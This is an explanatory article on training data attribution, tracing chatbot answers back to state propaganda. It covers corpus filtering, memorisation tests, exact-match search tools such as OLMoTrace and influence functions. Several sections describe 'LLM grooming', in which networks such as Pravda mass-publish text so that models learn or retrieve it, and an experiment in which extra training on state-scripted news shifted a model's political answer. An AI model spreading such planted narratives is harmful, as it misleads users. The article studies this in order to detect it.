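# Tracing language model outputs to propaganda in their training data

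## What it means to trace an output to a source

Training data attribution is the task of finding which items in a language model's training data account for something the model does. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Engineers use attribution for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. People who study influence operations want to use it to find which article, website or campaign a chatbot's answer goes back to when it repeats a false story that a government put into circulation.

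The "source" of an output can mean a document that corroborates it or one that contributed to it, a distinction Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborating document supports what the model wrote, whether or not it was in the training data. A contributing document is part of the reason the model wrote it. For example, a model may learn a claim from a tabloid in its training data, and a court record that was not in that data may corroborate the claim. Tracing propaganda means looking for contributing documents, although corroborating ones are usually much easier to find.

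### How text becomes a model

Most training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a foundation that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away, put 2.16 billion pages into its October 2026 archive alone. Developers combine many such archives and then discard most of the material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data along with its models. The developers started from 104 Common Crawl archives holding 252.6 billion documents. Filtering out spam, adult content, documents of odd length, repetitive documents and text not in English left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages inside documents and brought the count to 9.7 billion. The text that a developer finally trains on is called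 the corpus.

Some of these choices strongly affect later attempts to trace a claim. When the Olmo team found near-copies of a document, it kept only the most recently crawled one. If a state news agency publishes a story and thirty sites reprint it, the surviving copy may well be a reprint on a domain that nobody connects with the agency. The team also scored web pages with a quality classifier, dropped low-scoring pages and repeated some high-scoring ones up to seven times, so two articles that are equally common on the web can have very different weight in training.

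A page's design can determine whether a crawler captures its text at all. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, checked Common Crawl for sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reports that the sampled pages contained no article text, because the sites load their articles with JavaScript, which the crawler does not run. Press releases on the same domains load without JavaScript, and the crawl did capture their text.

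The next stage is pretraining. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers also known as its weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the quantity that training pushes down, the loss on a document of T tokens, as

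L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

In the sum of negative natural log probabilities, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Investigators can also use these token probabilities as evidence, because text from the corpus tends to get high ones, but so do clichés that never appeared in the corpus in that form.

The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens and then, in a stage called midtraining, trained on another 100 billion chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. Post-training turned it into a model that answers questions, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for correct results. The finished model has 32 billion parameters, about one for every 170 tokens of pretraining text, and no index linking parameters to documents.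 *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes knowledge stored this way as lossy, static after training and difficult to audit.

A chatbot can also draw on text outside its weights. With retrieval, the software around the model searches the web when the user asks a question and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this contextual knowledge, which is supplied with the question, from parametric knowledge, which is stored in the weights. When few reliable pages cover a topic, a situation known as a data void, the search may return mostly unreliable ones. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines this weakness in two current models. A developer can respond by blocking the offending domain, as DFRLab points out, but there is no such simple fix for text that has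 already shaped the weights.

An answer drawn from the supplied text can look identical to one drawn from the model's weights. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested existing methods on cases where the supplied text overlapped with what the weights already held, and every method did about as well as chance at telling which of the two an answer came from. Dates sometimes settle the question, because no text enters a model's training data after its training cutoff. An answer about a later event cannot have come from the weights except as a guess.

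### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Investigators who say that a model "learned" a piece of propaganda may mean that the text was in the training data, that the model has memorised it, or that the model would answer differently without it. An invented case shows how these claims differ. A website publishes an article claiming that the health minister of a fictional country, Ardania, sold donated vaccines to buy a vineyard. Later, a chatbot with no web access tells a user the same thing. The table gives four histories that would each lead to this answer.

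| What happened to the article | Is it in the training data? | Can the model recite it? | Would the answer change without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the only page that tells the story | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forty other sites tell the story in their own words | Yes | No | No |
| The developer discarded it as a near-copy but kept several lightly edited reprints | No | Yes | No |
| Several copies survived the filters, and forty other sites tell the story too | Yes | Yes | No |

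Presence in the data is the simplest of the three to define. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) calls a text a member if it belongs to the training collection and a non-member otherwise. Membership inference is the attempt to tell which it is from the model alone. It is harder to decide when two texts are the same. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) count a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with any training document. If n is small, a text that shares only a phrase with a training document counts as a member, while a large n misses a copy with a few words changed.

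Memorisation concerns what the model can produce. Investigators usually check for it with a completion test, giving the model the start of a text and seeing whether it continues the text correctly. Liu and colleagues took 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact occurrence from the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. Near-copies and shorter overlapping pieces had stayed in the data, and some passages were predictable, like a sequence of numbers. The third history in the table is therefore quite ordinary.

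A model's failure to reproduce a text does not show that the text was missing from its training data. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, in Common Crawl's 2023 archives, but could not get Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any of their content. DFRLab correctly concluded that archiving does not guarantee that text reaches a model, but Llama may have trained on these pages without memorising them.

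Whether the answer would change is a question about a counterfactual, the same model trained without the text. For Yu and colleagues, attribution is a prediction of just this kind: take the examples away, train again, and the behaviour disappears. One established measure applies the idea to memorisation itself. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it from work by Zhang and colleagues in 2023. For a text x,

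mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

The difference measures how much of the models' success with x comes from exposure to it, and is near zero when they would have succeeded without it. Estimating the averages takes many trained models. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair, one trained with the text and one without, gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Even a perfect value of mem(x) would describe only the text's own wording, so an investigator who cares about the vaccine story has to compare the models' answers to a question about the minister.

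*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies the with-and-without test to information placed in a model's input, where items are easy to remove. It counts an item as having no influence if the item only reinforces an answer the model would give anyway. If the same rule were applied to training data, neither the Ardania article nor any of the forty other pages that tell its story would count as an influence, even though the chatbot would have no story to repeat if all forty-one were removed.

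### What counts as the source, and of what

An investigator can trace an output to a single article, to the website that published it, or to a coordinated campaign that placed the same story on many sites. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, defines the influence of a group of training examples by comparing the full model with one trained as if the whole group had been absent. The campaign behind the vaccine story may have a large effect even if no single article has any. Tracing an output to a campaign is less precise, because a finding about the campaign is weak evidence about any particular page. Someone also has to decide first which pages belong to the campaign.

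Copied wording is the easiest kind of output to trace. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued it almost word for word. A match of that length does not happen by chance, but the test does not show whether the text came from RT's own page or a reprint.

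A false claim may lose all of its original wording but keep an unusual name or detail that can be searched for. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that several chatbots repeated a Russian story about the death of a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen, who the Danish military says does not exist. Few pages would connect that name with that event unless they derived from the same fabrication, but the name does not show which of those pages a given chatbot drew on.

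Slant is much harder to trace. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked an open-weight model, in Chinese, "Is China an autocracy?" They put the same question to a version of the model with extra training on news scripted by the Chinese government. The original answered that China is an autocratic country, and the retrained version called it a democratic one. The researchers knew what had changed because they had done the extra training themselves. An investigator who gets the second answer from a commercial chatbot has no odd name to search for and perhaps no borrowed sentence, and thousands of documents may each have contributed a little. Even to show that the answer is slanted, the investigator needs something to compare it with, such as the answer to the same question in another language. A difference between the two could still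 have other explanations, since Chinese-language text written without official involvement may also be more favorable to China, and a developer can shift political answers in post-training.

### Laundering and the Pravda network

Claims and slant are even harder to trace after laundering, in which others repeat a source's text or claims until the origin is no longer visible. Waight and colleagues searched an open corpus for Chinese documents that share long runs of words with government-scripted or government-curated news. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news domain, so a list of official websites would have missed most of them. Waight and colleagues add that a chatbot can do the last step of laundering itself by restating official rhetoric as seemingly neutral information.

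The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that launder Russian state media and similar material by republishing it in bulk. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) notes that the network has no connection with the Russian media outlets of the same name. VIGINUM, the French government's watchdog for foreign digital interference, identified the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 sites that wrote nothing of their own. They copied from Russian and pro-Russian social media accounts, mostly on Telegram, from Russian news agencies, and from the official sites of local institutions. Five portals aimed at Western countries published 152,464 articles in under three months of 2023, but they had few readers, averaging about 31,000 visits each that November.

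LLM grooming could explain why the sites publish so much text for so few readers. The term means publishing in bulk so that language models will learn the material or find it when they search. DFRLab considers that intention almost certain, while VIGINUM described an effort to reach people, partly through search engines. Both interpretations rest largely on how the sites behave, and both could be true.

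The network has grown since. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) identifies the operator as TigerWeb, a Crimea-based company, and counts more than 150 sites and over eighty languages. As of March 2026, the outlets the network copied most were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT, but it also spreads stories from other sources. On 3 February 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels spread a story that President Zelenskyy had told the Belgian prime minister by phone that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". All cited an article by Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, and no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call. If a chatbot repeats the story, its source could be the station's article, a particular Pravda site, or the campaign that spread the text in a dozen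 languages. Olmo 3 was released in 2025, before the story appeared, so it could repeat the story only after retrieving it or receiving it in a prompt.

Waight and colleagues call the Chinese material "state-coordinated media", meaning news that the state has scripted or curated, whoever publishes it. They avoid the word "propaganda" because, they say, people use it as a "political cudgel" against media they oppose. They apply their term to 530,694 newspaper articles that they traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries officially approved content. The term is practical because a researcher can check whether a text came from a government script without judging whether it is true or manipulative. It is also narrower than "propaganda". It includes a TASS report on a Pravda site but may exclude a pro-war blogger's post on the same site.

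### What an investigator can see

How well an investigator can answer these questions depends on access, and the methods differ in how much they need. With chat only, the investigator types prompts and reads answers. Some interfaces also show token probabilities, so the investigator can measure how likely the model is to produce a given text without waiting for it to do so. Open weights are parameters that anyone can download, so a researcher can run the model without the developer's filters or train it further. An open corpus is a training dataset that anyone can download and search. Most open-weight models, including Llama 3.1, lack one. Full records would add the filtering rules, the order of training, intermediate versions of the model, the post-training data and, for a live chatbot, a log of the pages it fetched. Olmo 3 comes close on the training side, although Ettinger and colleagues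 note that even their published training mixes are reconstructions of what the runs sampled.

There are five competing views of how to trace an output to a source. On the first, the source is the text that the output repeats, so an investigator should search the corpus for matching words. On the second, the source is the text that changed the model, so the investigator should estimate how the output would differ if each document had counted for less in training. The third view treats text that the model can complete, or to which it assigns a high probability, as a sign of what it learned. On the fourth, influence shows only across many outputs, so the investigator should compare languages, or models with different training. On the fifth, chatbots mostly retrieve propaganda during a search, so their training data is the wrong place to look. The views differ on whether a textual match or an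 influence score identifies a cause, whether any test can separate the effect of one article from that of its many copies, and how much an outsider can establish when only the developer has the training records.

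## The view that the source is the text an output repeats

The simplest way to trace an output is to search the training data for its words. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has built public tools for this. Researchers on text reuse, who study how newspapers copy from news agencies and each other, have long compared documents in a similar way. Anyone can read and judge a matching passage, and a second investigator who repeats the search on the same corpus will find the same one. The search takes seconds and does not involve the model. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) consider word-for-word matching the most direct connection between a model's output and its training data. They add that the classical alternative, estimating how much each document influenced the model, takes too much computation to run on trillions of tokens.

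### Finding a phrase in trillions of tokens

Reading the whole corpus for every query would take far too long. A suffix array solves this by sorting the text once, in advance. Take a corpus that consists of the five words "the minister sold the vaccines". It has five suffixes, which are the stretches that start at some word and run to the end. In alphabetical order they are:

| Starts at word | Suffix |
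|---|---|
| 2 | minister sold the vaccines |
| 3 | sold the vaccines |
| 1 | the minister sold the vaccines |
| 4 | the vaccines |
| 5 | vaccines |

The suffix array is the left-hand column: 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. Each occurrence of a phrase in the corpus is the beginning of a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To count "the", a program only has to find the first and last entries that begin with it, here the third and fourth. It looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the search on that half. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 such steps.

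In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes up about 10 terabytes, and one machine built it in two days. Counting how often a phrase occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

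An index several times the size of the text is a problem for anyone who wants to search the raw web. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a compressed index that is 44% of the size of the text. It stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others as needed. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl archives from early 2025, and opened the index to the public. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for a short phrase and 25 seconds for a very long one. A hit in these archives does not show that any developer trained on the page.

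Short matches are weak evidence of copying. Liu, Min and colleagues took human-written documents from the Pile, an open corpus, and searched the rest of the corpus after removing documents that overlapped heavily with them. At each point in a document, they looked for the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in the searched text. The median run was six tokens long. People who write independently evidently share runs of that length often, so a six-token match between a chatbot's answer and an RT article is no evidence of copying.

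### How OLMoTrace gets from an answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace, which Ai2 launched in April 2025, applies infini-gram to a whole chatbot answer. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from the model's pretraining, midtraining and post-training data.

The program first finds the longest matching spans, which are runs of tokens in the answer that occur word for word in the training data and do not lie inside a longer match. A span cannot continue past a full stop or line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word. The sorted list makes this step fast because the program needs only one lookup per token of the answer. Each lookup searches for the text from that token to the end of the answer. The corpus hardly ever contains all of that text, but the search stops at the place in the list where it would belong, and one of the two neighbouring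 entries shares the longest possible beginning with it.

Most of these spans are ordinary phrases, so the program next keeps the unusual ones. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products. A span of five tokens that each make up one in a thousand tokens of the corpus has a product of 10⁻¹⁵. A span of ten tokens that each make up one in twenty has a product of about 10⁻¹³, so the program would keep the shorter span first. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also tried keeping the longest spans, but the documents they got were less relevant.

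For each span, the program fetches up to ten documents that contain it, choosing ten at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans, combines excerpts that come from the same document, and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula from search engines:

score = Σ rarity(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

The sum runs over the words w of the query, here the user's prompt together with the answer. In the formula, f is the number of times w occurs in the document, and rarity(w) is higher the fewer documents contain w. The constants k and b are commonly 1.5 and 0.75. With these values, in a document of average length, a word's contribution is equal to its rarity if it occurs once, 1.43 times its rarity if it occurs twice, and only 2.17 times its rarity if it occurs ten times. A document scores well if it contains many of the query's rare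 words, in any order. OLMoTrace uses BM25 only to sort what the exact search has found, so BM25 cannot add a document that the search missed.

Finding the spans and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average for 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use. To measure relevance, Liu, Blanton and colleagues had an expert, and then GPT-4o, rate the top documents from an early version on a scale of 0 to 3. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.73, so the team used GPT-4o to tune the system. In the final version, the first document scored 1.82 on average and the top five scored 1.50. About 63% of the first documents got a 2 or a 3, and the rest were too broad, too vague or about something else. The scale measures only whether a document is on the right topic, so an article debunking the story about the Ardanian minister's vineyard could get a 3.

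The developers warn users not to assume that the documents caused the answer, and not to treat them as evidence or citations that back it up. Ai2 was less careful when it released Olmo 3 in November 2025. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it told users that they can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". The search does not show whether a matching text caused the output.

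The same announcement extended the tool to Olmo 3. At launch, Ai2 had offered it for two sizes of OLMo 2 and the smaller OLMoE. The method would work for any model, but running it requires the full training data. Even when the corpus is open, investigators should check what an index contains. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that infini-gram's public index for OLMo 2 lacks the data from the last stage of pretraining, which OLMoTrace includes.

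### Counting shared runs of words

Exact search misses copies with small formatting differences. A curly quotation mark in place of a straight one, or a line break in a different position, changes the token sequence, so the number of matches is a minimum count of the copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* therefore searches for single sentences of 10 to 16 words, which are long enough to be distinctive and short enough to avoid such changes. It also recommends checking that the index is working before trusting a count of zero, because an index that is down also returns no matches.

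Changed names make a source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. In pieces of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first. A method that compared sets of small fingerprints did much better because it did not need one unbroken match. News copy that substitutes a different minister or city should cause the same problem.

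Researchers on text reuse avoid much of it by counting all the short runs that two documents have in common, wherever they occur. Take two sentences about the invented minister:

- Health minister Oren Vask sold donated vaccines to buy a vineyard abroad
- Sources in the capital confirm he sold donated vaccines to buy a vineyard abroad

The first has 12 words and so 8 distinct five-word runs (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on). The second has 14 words and 10 runs. The last eight words are the same in both, and they contain 4 runs. When no run repeats within a text, cosine similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

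4 / √(8 × 10) = 4 / √80 ≈ 0.45

Two texts with no run in common score 0, and two identical texts score 1. If the second writer changes "vineyard" to "villa", two of the four shared runs disappear and the score falls to 2/√80, or about 0.22.

The threshold score for copying is a matter of judgment. Waight and colleagues, who used this measure to look for Chinese state-coordinated media in an open corpus, set it at 0.2. Two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third text. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, and both figures rose with the score. As many as one in seven matches just above the threshold may therefore be two writers using the same stock phrases.

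A higher threshold would remove most of these false matches, but it would also remove real copies on long pages. If a news article with 400 distinct runs appears in full on a page that has 10,000, the score is 400/√(400 × 10,000), or exactly 0.2, and a few more advertisements would push the page below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch such pages, along with many that share only fixed expressions. When Waight and colleagues needed ordinary Chinese documents for comparison, they kept state text out by accepting only documents that scored below 0.1 against every item of state-coordinated media.

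Most of their matches were partial. Crawled pages often combine several unrelated items, and the assistants most often judged that at least one document in the pair had no central focus. A match at 0.2 is good evidence that two pages share passages, but the pages may well be about different events.

Xu and colleagues use a measure that does not penalise long pages. They cut a text into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculate what share of the pieces occurs anywhere in the corpus. They call the text "clean" if the share is below 20% and "dirty" if it is 80% or more. They designed the test to find exam questions that have leaked into training data, but it would work equally well on a propaganda article. Since the pieces may come from different documents, a high share does not prove that the corpus contains the whole article.

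### Paraphrase, translation and slant

A good paraphrase may not share even one five-word sequence with its original, and a translation almost never does. Several kinds of search allow the wording to differ. Each finds more matches, but those matches are weaker evidence of the source.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) keeps the suffix array but also finds passages in which words have been replaced, added or dropped. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. The program builds up the query one word at a time, trying similar words at each position and dropping any combination as soon as it finds that the combination never occurs in the corpus. This keeps the number of combinations manageable, and 95% of searches in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens finished within 0.28 seconds. The method can find a copy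 in which an editor changed a few words, but it still follows the order of the query. It also rates "gold medal" and "bronze medals" as fairly similar, with a score of about 0.62. This is a weakness when tracing propaganda, because changing one word can turn an accusation into a denial.

BM25 can search a whole corpus as well as rank a short list. Because it ignores word order and gives rare words the most weight, it can find a story that has been completely reworded but keeps an unusual name, such as that of the nonexistent F-16 instructor Jepp Hansen. It will find fact-checks of the story just as easily. A search for the Latin spelling will miss Russian pages that spell the name in Cyrillic.

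Embedding search can match passages that share no words. A model converts every passage in the corpus into a vector that represents its meaning, and the program looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to that of the output. If the model has learned several languages, it can match translations too. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) combines such an index with a suffix array to catch paraphrases that exact search misses. It computes a passage's vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens, which ignores their order, so "Russia attacked Ukraine" and "Ukraine attacked Russia" get nearly the same vector. More elaborate models take order into account, but Yoneda and colleagues say that embedding search captures coarse similarity of topic. Unlike exact search, it is also not guaranteed to find every match.

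These methods are little help in tracing slant. An embedding search can return thousands of pages about Chinese democracy, but their similarity to a chatbot's answer does not show which of them, if any, influenced the answer.

### From the host to the originator

Even when the search finds an exact copy, the text often first appeared on a different page. If 200 pages in the corpus contain a sentence, OLMoTrace shows ten of them at random, so the original page has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing. The original may also be missing from the corpus, if the developers kept a reprint instead.

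The Chinese material shows that the site hosting a text can be misleading about its source. Waight and colleagues found that the ten websites with the most pages matching state-coordinated media included the official news agency Xinhua and the central government's own site. The ten also included a biotechnology company (1,892 pages), a site for reading fiction (1,598) and a machine manufacturer (1,571). The manufacturer's site had the same number of matching pages as a newspaper site belonging to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The manufacturer is very unlikely to have written the matching text on its site, but a search result gives only the page's address, which doesn't identify the writer.

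Publication dates can help to reconstruct the path a text took. Schlessinger, Bennet and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media*, collected 618,328 quotations from news articles published in Europe and Russia in 2018 and 2019, and recorded every case in which one outlet used a quotation after another. They gave the most weight to quotations that only two outlets used, because important statements appear everywhere regardless. A single shared quotation may only mean that two reporters attended the same press conference, but that is unlikely to explain why one outlet repeatedly follows another. Schlessinger and colleagues estimate that when other Russian outlets used a quotation after state-controlled media did, the state outlets' use of it was the cause in 24.2% of cases. For Radio Echo Moscow, a liberal station known for its independence, the figure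 was 24.7%.

An outlet can be the first to publish a message that someone else wrote. In coverage of the end of a nuclear arms treaty in 2019, the Russian-language service of TASS had more influence than any other outlet, but the slant of that influence was fairly neutral because other outlets were taking American officials' statements from it. The method also needs reliable dates for the whole chain of copies. A corpus stripped of near-copies, like that of Olmo 3, doesn't contain them, so the investigator has to look for earlier versions in news archives.

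Starting from a text whose origin is already known is much easier. Waight, Yuan and colleagues, in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), used leaked propaganda directives to identify government-written articles among about ten million from Chinese newspapers. Newspapers reprinted these articles with light changes, and increasingly word for word, according to *Speaking with One Voice*, a research brief on the study from Stanford's SCCEI. With such a collection, an investigator can connect a page on the manufacturer's site to the government, no matter how many sites copied the text in between. Dated TASS reports and Telegram posts could serve the same purpose for the Pravda network.

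A match with a script does not always mean that the text came from that script. Waight and colleagues think that most of their matches probably come from standard official language spreading across the Chinese internet, and fewer from crawlers visiting outlets that have to print the scripts. Many officials and journalists use the same set phrases for the same subjects, so a page that contains them can be traced to the state's way of writing about a subject such as a party congress, but perhaps not to any one article.

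## The view that the source is the text that changed the model

On the counterfactual view, an article is a source of an answer only if the model would have answered differently without that article in its training data, whether or not the article and the answer share any wording. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for this kind of attribution, states that shared words and similar meanings usually do not predict how a training text affects a model.

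The direct test is to retrain the model without the article, which takes a full training run for each article. Dividing the credit fairly among documents that act together would take a run for every possible subset of them, or 1,024 runs for ten documents. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate what retraining without an article would do. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks.

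### From removing a document to a formula

Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss, or prediction error, over all n documents. Each document has a weight of 1/n in that average. Koh and Liang treat removing a document z as a change in its weight. They add a small amount ε to the weight and work out how the best parameters change. Setting ε to −1/n reduces the weight to zero, which is the same as removing the document.

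The gradient of a document's loss has one number per parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the parameters that minimize the total loss, the gradients of all the documents add up to zero. If one document is removed, the best parameters shift to where the remaining gradients add up to zero.

How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, which the Hessian (H) describes. The Hessian is a table with a row and a column for every parameter, and its entries show how the slope for one parameter changes when another parameter moves. Where the loss rises steeply around its minimum, a given pull moves the parameters only a little. Where the loss is almost flat, the same pull moves them a long way. The shift is therefore the pull divided by the curvature, and with many parameters "dividing" means multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian:

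shift in parameters after removing z ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient(z)

The last step is the effect on the query, which is the output under investigation. Multiplying the query's own gradient by the shift, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the change in the query's loss:

change in loss on the query ≈ (1/n) × gradient(query) · H⁻¹ · gradient(z)

A positive result means that the document supported the output, because the model would predict the query less well without it. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, similarly take a positive score to mean that the model would be less confident without the example. A negative score means that the document made the output less likely. The sign doesn't show what the document argues, so a fact-check of the story about the Ardanian minister could get a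 positive score if training on it made the model more likely to repeat the story.

A model with a single parameter θ, fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, shows how the formula works. If the loss for a number z is ½(z − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 5. The gradient for 9 is θ − z = −4, and the curvature is 1. Removing 9 should shift θ by ⅓ × 1 × (−4) = −1.33, to 3.67, but refitting the model to 2 and 4 gives 3. The table shows the same calculation for each number, with the effect on a query of 7, whose gradient is −2.

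| Number removed | Predicted mean | Mean after refitting | Predicted change in the loss on 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00 | 6.50 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 5.50 | −0.67 |
| 9 | 3.67 | 3.00 | +2.67 |

Each predicted shift has the right direction but only two-thirds of the right size, because the formula divides by the curvature of all three numbers when only two are left. Koh and Liang's derivation includes the necessary correction, then drops it as too small to matter. Here the correction would lower the curvature from 1 to ⅔ and give the correct shift of −2. For one document among billions, the correction is tiny, but it could matter for a campaign that supplied a large share of what a model read on some subject.

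The formula also assumes that training has reached the one best set of parameters, but developers of language models stop training earlier, and many different sets would fit the data equally well. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore replace the Hessian with a related table and add a small constant, called damping, so that it can be inverted. The resulting score estimates only the effect on the finished model of changing the weight of one document while keeping the model's parameters and other predictions close to where they were. Retraining from the beginning could give a different result.

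Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, make the related point that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing it are different interventions, so an investigator who wants to know the effect of one cannot rely on an estimate for another. If the vaccine story were removed from the training data, the model might say nothing about the minister, but if an accurate profile replaced it, the model might deny the story.

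The formula also works for text that the model was not trained on, because the estimated effects of adding and removing a document are equal in size and opposite in sign. A researcher could compute a score for a Pravda article on Llama 3.1, whose training data is not public, using other text to estimate the curvature. A high score would show that training on the article makes the answer more likely, but not that the article was in the training data.

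### What Koh and Liang found, and why their method did not scale

Koh and Liang's models were very small. One recognised handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, and another had 2,616 parameters. But some of their results suggest that a useful training example need not look like the output it supports. They trained the last layer of a large image-recognition network to tell dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs.

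In another experiment, they trained a model on data from about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They had removed most of the children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. Each of the four had an influence score 30 to 40 times as large as the next patient's. Examining the model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

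The Hessian of the digit model has about 61 million entries. For a model with 32 billion parameters, like the larger Olmo 3, it would have about 10²¹ entries, and inverting it would take about 10³¹ operations. Koh and Liang computed the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient without building the full Hessian. They approximated this product through a series of small corrections, then compared it with the gradient of each training example. Grosse and colleagues point out that an accurate result often takes thousands of corrections, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

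The gradients of the training documents are a second obstacle. The investigator needs one for every document in the search, and each has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a single document's gradient takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

### How the approximations save work

The simplest approximation leaves out the curvature (the Hessian). If training on a document would move the parameters in much the same direction as training on the query, the two gradients have a large dot product and the document scores high. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *dattri-LLM* that TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, while simpler versions use one checkpoint. Koh and Liang had already shown that leaving out the Hessian can give misleading results. In their test on images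 of the digits 1 and 7, every training image of a 7 then appeared to help the model recognise a 7, although many of them made it harder.

TRAK and TrackStar make each gradient much shorter by multiplying it by a fixed table of random numbers. Dot products between the shortened gradients are close to those between the originals. The shorter length also makes some correction for curvature practical again. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the entries of the shortened gradients vary together, which takes one pass over the training data.

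One setting that Liu, Zhou and colleagues use reduces each layer's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, has 448 such layers, so about 1.8 million numbers represent a document instead of 32.5 billion. At two bytes per number, that is 3.7 megabytes per document. A store for the 9.7 billion documents that survived Olmo 3's filters would still fill about 36 petabytes. Once the store exists, an investigator can run new queries on it without reprocessing the documents.

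K-FAC keeps more of the curvature by breaking it into factors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights, the layer's part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. K-FAC replaces this with two tables of a million entries each, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at the outputs vary together. This is exact only if the inputs are unrelated to those gradients, and K-FAC also ignores any interaction between layers. EK-FAC keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one separately, which requires another pass over the data. Quirke and colleagues note that both methods still need many times as much memory as the model's parameters unless the investigator also compresses the gradients.

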